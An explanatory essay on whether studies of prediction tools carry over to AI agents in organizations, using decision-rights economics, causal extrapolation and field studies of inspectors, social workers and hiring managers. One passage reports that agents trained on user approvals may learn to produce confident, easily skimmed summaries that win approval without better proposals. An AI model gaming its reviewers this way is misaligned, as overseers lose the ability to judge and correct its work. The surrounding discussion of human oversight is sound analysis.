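# Do studies of prediction tools tell us how AI agents will change who decides in organizations?

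## Decision rights, prediction tools and AI agents

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers have long used software that scores or ranks cases to help people decide, for example, which loans to grant, which patients to see first and whom to interview. Since 2023, many organizations have added systems that run on large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Some of these systems answer questions and draft documents, while others also send messages, change records or move money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, cites a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with AI agents.

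Prediction tools and AI agents can both change who decides what in an organization, even when the formal reporting lines stay the same. Field studies have documented this for tools that produce scores and recommendations, but there is less evidence for language-model systems. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and the design of work and found only 14 that dealt directly with who holds decision authority. That count is a rough gauge at best, because more than half of the 120 papers concern "Industry 5.0", a policy programme for manufacturing. Whether the older findings apply to the newer systems depends on what those findings were about. The economics of organizations has useful terms for describing this.

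### Having the right and having the say

A decision right is the recognized power to make a given decision within an organization. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as the right to decide on an action and to take it. They use "right" in a non-moral sense, to mean only that the holder's decision will take effect. One of their examples is a machine operator who may run and maintain the machine but may not sell it and keep the money.

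Jensen and Meckling also explain why organizations spread decision rights so widely. Decisions go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge, but much of that knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine, is hard to pass on. An organization can get the knowledge to the person who holds the decision right, or it can give the right to someone who already has the knowledge. Software that makes knowledge easier to pass on affects that choice, which is one reason to expect it to change who holds authority.

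*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the official right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. For example, a school principal has the right to set the timetable, but her deputy draws it up every summer because he knows which teachers share a car and which labs are free on Thursdays. She could send it back, but she signs it because any change she made without knowing what he knows would probably make it worse. The deputy therefore has real authority over the timetable, although formal authority remains with the principal. Aghion and Tirole model this kind of situation, in which a boss approves a proposal despite being too busy or too poorly informed to judge it.

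New software can shift real authority without changing any job description, so someone who studied only job descriptions would miss the change.

### The four steps of a decision

Most decisions in organizations involve several acts, often by different people. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large companies survive when the managers who run them own little of them. To do so they divided the decision process into four steps:

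- **Initiation:** someone generates a proposal.
- **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation:** someone carries out what the ratifier chose.
- **Monitoring:** someone measures how well the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people typically do both, and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesize that organizations give management and control to different people when the decision-makers bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions. Otherwise a manager could propose, approve and carry out a project that mainly benefits the manager. Fama and Jensen point out that auditors apply the same idea to clerical work, recommending that the person responsible for billing have no part in receiving or recording customers'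 payments.

That argument is about self-interested people, so it applies only loosely to software, which has no career to protect. The four steps are still useful for working out what someone means by saying that AI has "taken over" a decision. They could mean that software now writes the proposals, or that it approves them without anyone checking them. A manager would need to do different things to reverse each change.

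### Prediction tools, assistants and agents

A prediction tool is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation for one defined decision. A credit score is the familiar case. An assistant is a general-purpose language-model system that answers, summarizes or drafts on request. An agent is a language-model system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. ("Tools" in this last sense are functions that the model can call, for instance a web search or a database update.)

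The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent document in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. Staufer and colleagues set fairly demanding criteria for their catalogue. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer.

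Write access probably matters most for who decides. A system that can change a record or send a payment can complete a decision, whereas one that only produces text needs a person to do the rest. Some products do both. Twelve of the 30 products in the catalogue are chat applications with tools attached, so an employee can ask for a summary in one message and have the system file the report in the next.

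The type of software also doesn't determine its role in a decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three domains, sorts workplace AI by whether it supported a worker's decision, made a decision that the worker then had to explain, or directed the worker's work. Recommendations could also direct work when organizations expected professionals to start from them, as one participant described: "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

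### One invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a furniture maker receives an invoice for €18,400 from a hinge supplier. An accounts clerk checks it against the purchase order and the delivery note and proposes payment. The purchasing manager approves or rejects the payment. If it is approved, a colleague in the treasury department schedules the bank transfer. Every quarter, the financial controller reviews a sample of paid invoices and discusses any mistakes with the people who made them.

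Now the company buys a fraud-detection tool that shows a score from 0 to 100 beside each invoice. The hinge invoice scores 71. The clerk still proposes and the manager still approves, so nobody has lost a right, but the score may change what the manager does. She may call the supplier, or she may refuse because refusing feels safer than explaining later why she paid. If the company adds a rule that blocks every invoice scoring above 70, the right to ratify those invoices passes to whoever set that threshold.

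Suppose the company uses an assistant instead. The clerk has it read the invoice, the order, the delivery note and six weeks of email with the supplier. It drafts an approval memo that recommends paying in full because the two missing boxes arrived on the 14th. The clerk changes a sentence and sends the memo to the manager. Formally, the clerk has initiated the decision and the manager will ratify it, but the assistant's draft has already shaped which facts the manager sees and which course of action she considers first.

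Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, distinguishes a prediction, which is an input to a decision, from a language model's recommendation, which is a proposed action with a rationale attached. Park argues that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, divides the output of such systems into evidence, a candidate recommendation and a stated level of confidence, and warns against combining them into one measure of trust. The fraud score gave the manager little besides evidence. The memo may present all three together in a page of fluent prose, leaving her to separate them.

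Finally, suppose the company connects an agent to its accounting software and its bank. The finance director sets a standing rule that the agent may approve invoices under €25,000 if they match an order and a delivery, and must pass the rest to the purchasing manager. The agent matches the hinge invoice to an order and a delivery, approves it and schedules the transfer for Friday, without the manager ever seeing the invoice.

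| Step | With a fraud score | With a drafted memo | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Clerk | Clerk, starting from the assistant's draft | Agent |
| Ratification | Purchasing manager, with the score in view | Purchasing manager, relying on the memo | Agent, within the finance director's limit |
| Implementation | Treasury | Treasury | Agent |
| Monitoring | Controller | Controller | Controller, from samples and the agent's log |

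With the agent, a single system proposes, approves and pays. Fama and Jensen would expect an organization to avoid giving one employee all three tasks. The finance director still holds formal authority, which she exercised once, in advance, for every invoice under the limit. Whether she also has real authority depends on how well she foresaw which invoices her rule would let through, and on whether the controller's sample is large enough to catch what she did not foresee.

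Designers of financial software have not settled how such a rule should work. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) counts an agent's output as economically consequential when it can influence approvals or accounting entries, among other things. According to the paper, earlier research explains why agents can act and how organizations may divide tasks, but does not specify how an agent's proposal gains narrowly limited financial authority when a transaction occurs.

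### Generality, autonomy and opacity

Assistants and agents differ from prediction tools in many ways. Three of them bear directly on whether old findings are a good guide.

Generality is the range of tasks that one system can do. The fraud tool does one job, so a researcher can compare invoice approvals before and after its introduction. The assistant that drafted the memo may also have summarized a tender, rewritten a job advertisement and answered a question about sick pay that same week. Nobody chose those uses one at a time, and the company may have no record of which decisions the drafts contributed to. Park lists several uses that come well before a decision, including sorting incoming cases, proposing alternatives and condensing long documents for managers. A study of a tool that serves one decision could measure the effect on that decision accurately and still provide little evidence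 about small effects spread over hundreds of others.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system operates without its user's involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead defines autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control. The first definition is more useful for organizations because it describes something that a person chose and can change. If the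 finance director cuts the agent's invoice limit from €25,000 to zero, the purchasing manager approves every invoice again, even though the software is as capable as before.

Autonomy is also distinct from authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses "authority" for which decisions an agent may make and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them. Users seem to draw similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how closely people should stay involved and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

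Findings about prediction tools may not apply to autonomous agents, because the studies usually involve a person who decides whether to act on the tool's output. That person can override the tool by departing from its recommendation, and researchers can count how often this happens. An agent working under a standing limit may act without giving anyone a chance to override it. Researchers then couldn't tell from an override rate of zero whether people agreed with the agent. Staufer and colleagues note that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on their output.

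A system is opaque when people have difficulty seeing how it reached its result. Prediction tools can be opaque too, and vendors keep many scoring formulas secret. But the fraud score is one number from a fixed set of inputs, and an analyst could test it against past invoices. An agent's result may depend on dozens of intermediate steps and on training choices that the company had no part in. Park describes control at three levels: the vendor trains values and limits into the model, the organization writes prompts and workflows, and the user asks questions and applies judgement. The organization cannot observe or change what the vendor did. Public documentation does not help much. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their catalogue.

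If real authority depends on who is well informed, a system's opacity should weaken the authority of the person who signs off on its recommendation. This effect is not obviously stronger with a language model than with a predictive score. A memo drafted by a language model includes reasons, which a score lacks, though those reasons may or may not reflect how the system arrived at its recommendation.

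### What it means for a finding to carry over

A finding about prediction tools carries over if it also holds for assistants or agents. The finding can concern the direction, size or cause of a shift in authority, and evidence that one of these carries over is not evidence that the others do.

Suppose a study of the fraud score found that purchasing managers refused 10 invoices in 100 before the tool arrived and 7 in 100 afterwards. The direction of that result carries over to AI agents if refusals also fall once managers work from memos an agent has drafted, and the size carries over if they fall by about as much. A shared cause is harder to establish. Managers with a score may have refused fewer invoices because the score drew on patterns across thousands of suppliers that they could not see for themselves, while managers with a memo may refuse fewer because checking it against six weeks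 of email takes an hour. Even if the two falls were identical, a company that wanted its managers to use their own judgement again would need to give them more information in the first case and more time in the second.

The same cause can also apply to both prediction tools and AI agents but shift authority in different directions. If authority goes to whoever has the information, a prediction tool that gives a manager a score should strengthen her position relative to the clerk who brings her the invoices, while an agent that works from files she never opens should weaken her position.

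## When a finding about one kind of tool can be applied to another

Extrapolation means using a result from one setting to predict what will happen in another. Philosophers of science and statisticians have worked out when such predictions are sound, mostly for drugs and development programmes. Their reasoning also applies when the tool changes. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, count predicting a treatment's effect from experiments on another version of it as a special case of their theory. A fraud score and an agent that pays invoices are two versions of a treatment in this sense, though they differ much more than two doses of a drug do.

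### The conditions a cause needs

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates "it works somewhere", which a good experiment can establish, from "it will work for us", which a decision-maker wants to know. Her main example is a nutrition programme in rural Tamil Nadu, India, that supplied extra food for young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then copied the design. Six years later, caregivers in the programme areas had learned more about feeding children, but malnutrition was as common there as in other areas.

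Cartwright follows the standard account, which gives two reasons for the failure. Families often gave a child the programme's food instead of her usual meal, which someone else ate. The programme also gave information to mothers, many of whom had little control over what the family ate, because men did the shopping and, in shared households, the mother-in-law was in charge.

Cartwright calls the other conditions that a cause needs its "support factors". In a later paper, *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), she asks for evidence, before anyone extrapolates, that the cause can play the same role in both settings and that at least some individuals in the new setting have a complete set of support factors. If a study finds that a fraud score changes purchasing managers' decisions, the support factors probably include a manager who sees the score before deciding, has time to think about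 it and is free to depart from it.

Two cases can share a label even when one lacks a support factor. The programme's food was extra food in Tamil Nadu but often wasn't in Bangladesh. Similarly, two companies may both report that "a human approves every payment" even if a manager at one examines six flagged invoices a day and a manager at the other clicks through 60 requests from an agent in a morning.

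### Comparing causal processes

Checking all this can require knowing so much about the new setting that the original study becomes unnecessary, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way around it, which he called comparative process tracing. In *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), Khosrowi explains the method using Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould.

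Experiments had shown that aflatoxin B1 causes cancer in several animal species, but the strength of the effect varied with how each species metabolized it. People exposed to the poison also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Steel's method is to trace the steps from poison to cancer in animals, then compare animals with humans at a late step through which any effect must pass. If the poison's influence reaches that step in humans, earlier differences between the species did not block it, so researchers don't need to examine most of the human process.

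Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much when nobody has yet tried the treatment in the new setting. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. Data from a region without nets cannot show whether people there would hang them over beds or use them for fishing. Researchers could ask residents what they would do, and Khosrowi recommends taking such qualitative evidence more seriously. He also warns that people may overestimate how well they will follow instructions. A company that has never used agents is in much the same position. Its records show how managers respond to scores, but it would have to ask the managers or run a trial to learn how they would respond to agents.

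According to Khosrowi, settings can differ in three ways. The mix of cases may differ. The same factor may also have a different effect. For example, extra lessons may help pupils in one place and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need them. Finally, a causal link that exists in one setting may be missing in the other. A difference in mix is the easiest to correct for, because the correction requires only arithmetic.

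### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for a difference in mix is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **P** is a probability in the setting that researchers studied, and **P\*** is a probability in the new setting.
- **y** is the outcome, and **x** is the treatment.
- **do(x)** means that someone imposes the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of merely observing who happened to receive it.
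- **z** is a characteristic that affects how people or cases respond, such as age. The vertical bar means "given".
- **Σ_z** means adding up the results for every value of z.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate the treatment's effect for each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can estimate the effect in New York without a second trial by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

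Suppose an insurer introduces a tool that recommends whether to pay each claim. In the motor department, claims handlers override 40% of its recommendations on claims that are quick to check, such as a cracked windscreen with one repair bill, and 10% on claims that are slow to check. Since 70% of motor claims are quick to check, the overall override rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%.

The insurer wants to predict the override rate in its household department, where leaks and burglaries produce long files and only 20% of claims are quick to check. Here y is an override, do(x) is the introduction of the tool, and z is whether a claim is quick or slow to check. If the household handlers override the tool on 40% of quick claims and 10% of slow ones, as the motor handlers do, the formula gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, about half the motor department's rate. A manager who saw only the two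 overall rates might wrongly conclude that the household handlers were less independent.

The answer depends on choosing the right z. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which correlates with age but does not itself change how people respond to the treatment. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older or younger than Angelenos with the same level, so results for each skill level need not match across the two cities. The insurer would make this mistake if it used the length of a file as a measure of how hard a claim is to check. A motor file may be short because the claim is simple, while a household file may be short because the surveyor has not visited yet.

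The formula also fails if the treatment changes z, as an assistant might. It can turn a 40-page file into a summary with a link to every invoice, or a one-line claim into three pages of argument. The insurer would then need to weight by the share of claims that are quick to check once handlers are working from the assistant's output, rather than the share from before it arrived.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in selection diagrams, which show causes and effects as a network of arrows. An extra marker points at each variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting. In the insurance example, a marker on z alone means that the departments differ only in their mix of claims, so the formula applies. A marker on y means that handlers may respond differently to the same kind of claim, so the motor department's 40% and 10% may no longer hold. If every variable has a marker,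 the two settings may share no mechanism, and the study provides no help.

### When the action comes before the review

Suppose the motor department replaces the tool with an agent. Under a standing rule, the agent settles every claim that is quick to check and sends the rest to a handler with a recommendation. The mix of claims hasn't changed, so the formula still gives an override rate of 31%. But handlers now see only the 30 slow claims in every 100 and override 10% of those, so the actual rate is 3% of all claims. If the insurer lets the agent settle the slow claims too, the rate falls to zero.

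The formula only works if someone sees each recommendation before it takes effect. Without that step it fails, even if the handlers' judgement is unchanged, and adding more detail about the claims would not fix it. The missing step is a causal link in Khosrowi's terms and a support factor in Cartwright's.

Handlers might still reverse some payments afterwards, but reversals are not a good substitute for overrides. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from not stepping in exceeds that cost. If recovering a payment takes €300 of staff time, a handler who would have refused a €120 overpayment in advance will now let it stand, though she may still pursue one of €4,000. Reversals would therefore be rarer than overrides and involve larger sums, even if she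 disagreed with the agent just as often.

### Who decides when the approver knows little

Aghion and Tirole's model can help us think about how much people's approval means when they review proposals in advance. "Approver" and "proposer" are clearer names here than the model's "principal" and "agent" because the proposer may be a person or an AI system.

The approver learns about the options with probability E, and the proposer does with probability e. An informed approver picks the option she prefers. If only the proposer is informed, the approver accepts the proposal, as the school principal did with her deputy's timetable. The proposer therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, though the approver always keeps the formal right to refuse.

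With e at 0.9, the outcomes for a well-informed and a poorly informed approver are as follows:

| Who determines the outcome | E = 0.8 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The approver, using her own information | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The proposer, through an uninformed approval | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Nobody, because neither is informed and nothing goes ahead | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The approver's share of real authority falls from 80% to 10%, even though the same person still signs. In the model, a prediction tool that informs her raises E, while an agent that sends her more proposals than she can read lowers it. Urgency also lowers E, because she investigates less thoroughly when she has less time to decide.

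Good proposals also give the approver less reason to investigate. In the model, α measures how well the proposer's preferred option serves her, where 1 means as well as her own choice would. Her gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − αe. With e at 0.9, raising α from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts that gain from 37% of the value of her best option to about 15%. An approver may therefore check less as an AI system improves because she gains less from checking, even if she is neither tired nor overly trusting.

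This makes override rates hard to interpret. In a simple version of the model with only two worthwhile options, α is also the chance that both parties prefer the same one, and the approver overrules a proposal with probability E × e × (1 − α). If e is 0.9, an approver who is informed 10% of the time and would disagree with 30% of proposals overrules about 2.7% of the time, as does one who is informed 80% of the time and would disagree with slightly under 4%. A high approval rate for a coding agent's actions could come from either kind of approver. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one measure of real authority, but caution that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail.

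The model's account of what motivates a proposer does not fit AI systems well. A human proposer works harder to find good options when the approver is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organization does best to keep its bosses somewhat overloaded, because this assures subordinates that their initiative will count. An AI system does not search harder in the hope of getting its way, so an organization that overloads the person approving an agent's actions loses control without gaining extra effort in return.

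Dixon points out that theories of delegation largely predate AI systems that take part in decisions, and proposes treating authority as a matter of degree. An investment firm might give an AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1 and give the remaining weight to an established method. If the AI recommends holding 60% in shares, the established method recommends 40% and the weight is one half, the firm holds 50%. This works for quantities but is less useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an agent sends an email.

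### Keeping people's effort when AI can decide

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider an organization that can give either a person or an AI the right to make a decision. The AI's choices may be closer to what the organization wants. But the person must make an effort to learn which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

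In the model, an organization that needs the person's effort is more likely to let the person decide. It is also more likely to spend less on making the AI reliable and to adopt an AI that may be biased. Spending less on reliability can make sense because a person who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes has little to gain from looking for them if the AI is nearly always right. An account of the research by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

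This theory applies to agents more directly than a study of scores does because it covers an AI that makes the decision itself. But it is a theoretical model and does not measure how much effort people actually withdraw. It also assumes that the organization can choose how reliable its AI will be, which is easier with a tool built for one decision than with a commercial language model. Customers cannot undo a vendor's value training, and in Park's experiments this kind of training made an open-weight model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances called for it.

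### The case that old automation research applies to agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that decades of research on automation apply even more strongly to AI agents. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails and needs help.

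Mitchell and colleagues argue that each generation of AI has made the operator's task harder. Someone checking a risk score has one output to assess, while generated text often has no single correct answer to compare it with. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them while also doing her own work. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In research the paper cites, even experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

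Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as it works. This difference is a good reason to expect more difficulty with agents, but it also means that Mitchell and colleagues have to show that the older findings still apply to them.

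The case for applying the older research to agents that ask permission is fairly strong, because both involve a person who watches a usually reliable system and must notice its rare errors. Steel's method suggests checking one late step, when the reviewer either rejects a faulty action or lets it through, because the effects of tiredness, lost skill and misplaced trust should all show up there. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could do the same with its prediction tool and compare the results, without tracing every psychological cause.

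The claim that the finding applies with greater force to agents is weaker, because it concerns the size of the effect. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment in which the same people supervised both a prediction tool and an agent. Some of its evidence comes from other activities, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The size of the effect should also depend on how an organization arranges the work. The remedies the paper lists include enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. If these work as intended, two companies with the same agent could get quite different results.

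Mitchell and colleagues also describe a problem that studies of prediction tools would be unlikely to reveal. If developers count users' approvals as success when training a system, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. Approvals would then rise without the proposals improving. Credit scoring models are usually trained on whether borrowers repaid, so a tired loan officer has at most an indirect effect on them.

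An agent that acts without asking cannot cause approval fatigue. Its users may still lose skills, perhaps faster than before, but a company that wanted to restore their control would first have to make the agent ask for their approval.

### The case that agents break the old categories

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, comes close to the opposite expectation. It argues that organizations have managed tools and workers in separate ways and that neither way suits agents. A company owns its tools and expects them to behave predictably, while it supervises its workers because they have aims of their own. It also owns its agents, but has to supervise them because their output can be unpredictable.

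According to the study, this creates four tensions. Companies must decide how far to standardize work that agents could adapt, when to invest in technology that changes quickly, how closely to supervise systems they bought to work independently, and whether to fit agents into existing processes or rebuild the processes around them. Ransbotham and colleagues recommend that technology, personnel and business departments regularly renegotiate what an agent may decide, rather than settle it permanently.

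The evidence comes from a spring 2025 survey of 2,102 people in 116 countries and interviews with 11 executives. BCG sponsored the research, and three of the five authors work there. In the survey, 76% of respondents said they saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. How people classify agents does not settle whether older findings apply, because things in the same category can work differently. Cartwright's example is three toasters on sale in Oxford, which did the same job but, she supposes, had different mechanisms inside. The same cause can also operate across categories. For example, a manager may approve an agent's payment without reading it for the same reason that she approves a trusted clerk's.

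Much of the rest concerns expectations. Ten percent of respondents agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% agreed that they will in three years. Ransbotham and colleagues describe this as expected growth of 250% in AI's decision-making authority, but the 250% refers to the share of respondents who agreed with a statement. The interviews suggest that human review was still common. Chevron's chief data and analytics officer said a person always reviews the output. Chandra Kapireddy, formerly of Truist Bank, doubted that any customer-facing use in financial services affected decisions without a human in the loop. Where people review the output before it takes effect, an important support factor for the older findings remains.

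The argument is more persuasive about what happens to the reviewers' jobs. A study of a prediction tool can compare a manager's decisions before and after the tool is introduced because she keeps the same job and the same right to decide. But among organizations that already used agents extensively, 45% of respondents expected fewer layers of middle management. If a company abolishes the purchasing manager's job when it brings in an agent, a finding about how often purchasing managers override a fraud score no longer applies to that company.

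## Field studies of risk scores and recommendation tools

Researchers have studied prediction tools in restaurant inspection, child protection, environmental enforcement, hiring, retail and the courts. In most of these settings people could ignore the tool, so researchers could look at how often they did and whether doing so improved the results.

### Inspectors who kept to their own lists

In early 2016, a large American city tried using algorithms to help its health inspectors choose which restaurants to visit. Inspectors had to visit every establishment twice a year but were reaching only 40% of them. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated the pilot in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, and a preliminary version by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describes it in detail.

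Before each two-week period, inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team then added the top-ranked restaurants from two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which also used ratings, opening hours and other data from the review site Yelp. The team shuffled all the restaurants into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it. Inspectors knew that the team had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but the city did not mention algorithms.

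Both algorithms were better than the inspectors at picking out restaurants with violations. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, weighted by seriousness. The algorithms' picks averaged about five more, the weight given to one serious hazard such as inadequate refrigeration. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had put in the top 20, but 29% of the simple algorithm's picks and 27% of the sophisticated one's.

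When the city asked inspectors why they departed from the lists, they most often answered that the lists ignored distance. But the algorithms had often picked a restaurant closer than the one an inspector drove to next. Inspectors also did not do noticeably better at reaching restaurants that were overdue, popular or especially dangerous. Glaeser and colleagues suspect that they were following rules of thumb, such as a belief that older businesses have more problems. The restaurants they favoured were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the sophisticated one's. In the published version, Kim and colleagues judge the inspectors slightly less harshly, saying that they departed from the recommendations partly to serve other goals of the department, though without serving those goals much better overall.

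Inspectors in the pilot visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and the city changed how it compiled the lists halfway through. Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, and if they were much cleaner than the visited ones, the algorithms' advantage would shrink. The inspectors' own rankings also recorded where they already planned to go, so the inspectors would probably have favoured those restaurants even if they had no opinion about the added ones.

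To see whether the city was unusual, Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments. All of them, including those that had tried using data to set priorities, left inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit. In the preliminary version, which covers 29 departments, one manager explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits around the start of the season, which software might not take into account. In another department, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations.

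### What workers knew that the software did not

A score can also improve people's decisions even when they don't follow it closely. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide, often within minutes, whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. For the other households, the team worked without the score, as before.

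Teams did not have to consult the score and could investigate whomever they liked. According to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of cases. Children in households with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Their score on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is about a tenth of the gap between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and those it did not.

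The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children in greater danger, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. The software worked mainly from a family's history with the agency and had no access to the new allegation. A child with no history would get a low score even if there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. If the family had a long history, the score would be high even when the new allegation did not amount to abuse. Because the score already summarized the history, teams seem to have spent more of their discussion on what had changed in the family. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the score made the person with formal authority better informed.

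Grimon and Mills also estimate, using a simulation, that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide for real families. There is also some doubt about the main result, because the effect on the harm index has a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers specified the index's six components in advance but not the combined index. The county's teams also had to reach unanimous decisions, so a restaurant inspector working alone might not get the same benefit.

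A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some further evidence that child-protection workers use scores sensibly. The county introduced a similar tool in 2016 and later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros, which made some scores wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions on correct and incorrect scores. Hotline workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a low score made no sense. The study was a retrospective comparison rather than an experiment, and many of the errors were mild.

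At Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, team leaders normally choose which legal analyst handles each case against a polluting company. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) had an algorithm, instead of the team leaders, assign 833 cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts. Team leaders assigned 572 cases to another 39. To keep the comparison fair, the algorithm first drew up case lists for all the analysts. The agency then erased the second group's lists and told team leaders to distribute those cases as they saw fit.

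The share of cases finished on time was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with algorithm-made lists than for those with manager-made lists. Around 40% of all cases in the study were finished on time. There was no detectable difference in fines or in how often companies appealed. The gap in on-time completion probably arose because managers matched analysts to cases. Experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases when managers assigned them, compared with 3 points when the algorithm did. The algorithm balanced workloads but did not account for analysts' skills. It had little chance to do so for 34 of them, because the agency hired them after it ran the software.

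The result is only suggestive. Without adjustment for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimated drop is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, so it could easily be due to chance. With the adjustment, a test that reshuffles the treatment among analysts gives a p-value of 0.07. Managers also had fewer analysts to place than usual and may have placed them more carefully.

The same experiment also tested a gentler use of the software, showing a suggested completion date beside some cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 points. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates helped mainly when managers had assigned the cases, but the estimated difference between those cases and the others is too imprecise to confirm this. The agency did not try letting managers amend the algorithm's lists, the arrangement most comparable to those in the other studies.

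### Working out whether an override was wise

An employer who sees a manager overrule a tool usually can't tell whether the manager had information the tool lacked or was wrong. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) investigated this using ordinary personnel records from 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still choose a lower-rated applicant.

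Introducing the test increased the time that new employees stayed by about 25%. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

To measure how much each manager overruled the test, Hoffman and colleagues calculated an exception rate for every pool of applicants:

Exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ M

- **Y** and **R** are the numbers of yellow and red applicants whom the manager hired.
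- **g** and **y** are the numbers of green and yellow applicants whom the manager did not hire.
- **M** is the largest value that the expression in square brackets could take, given the pool and the number of jobs.

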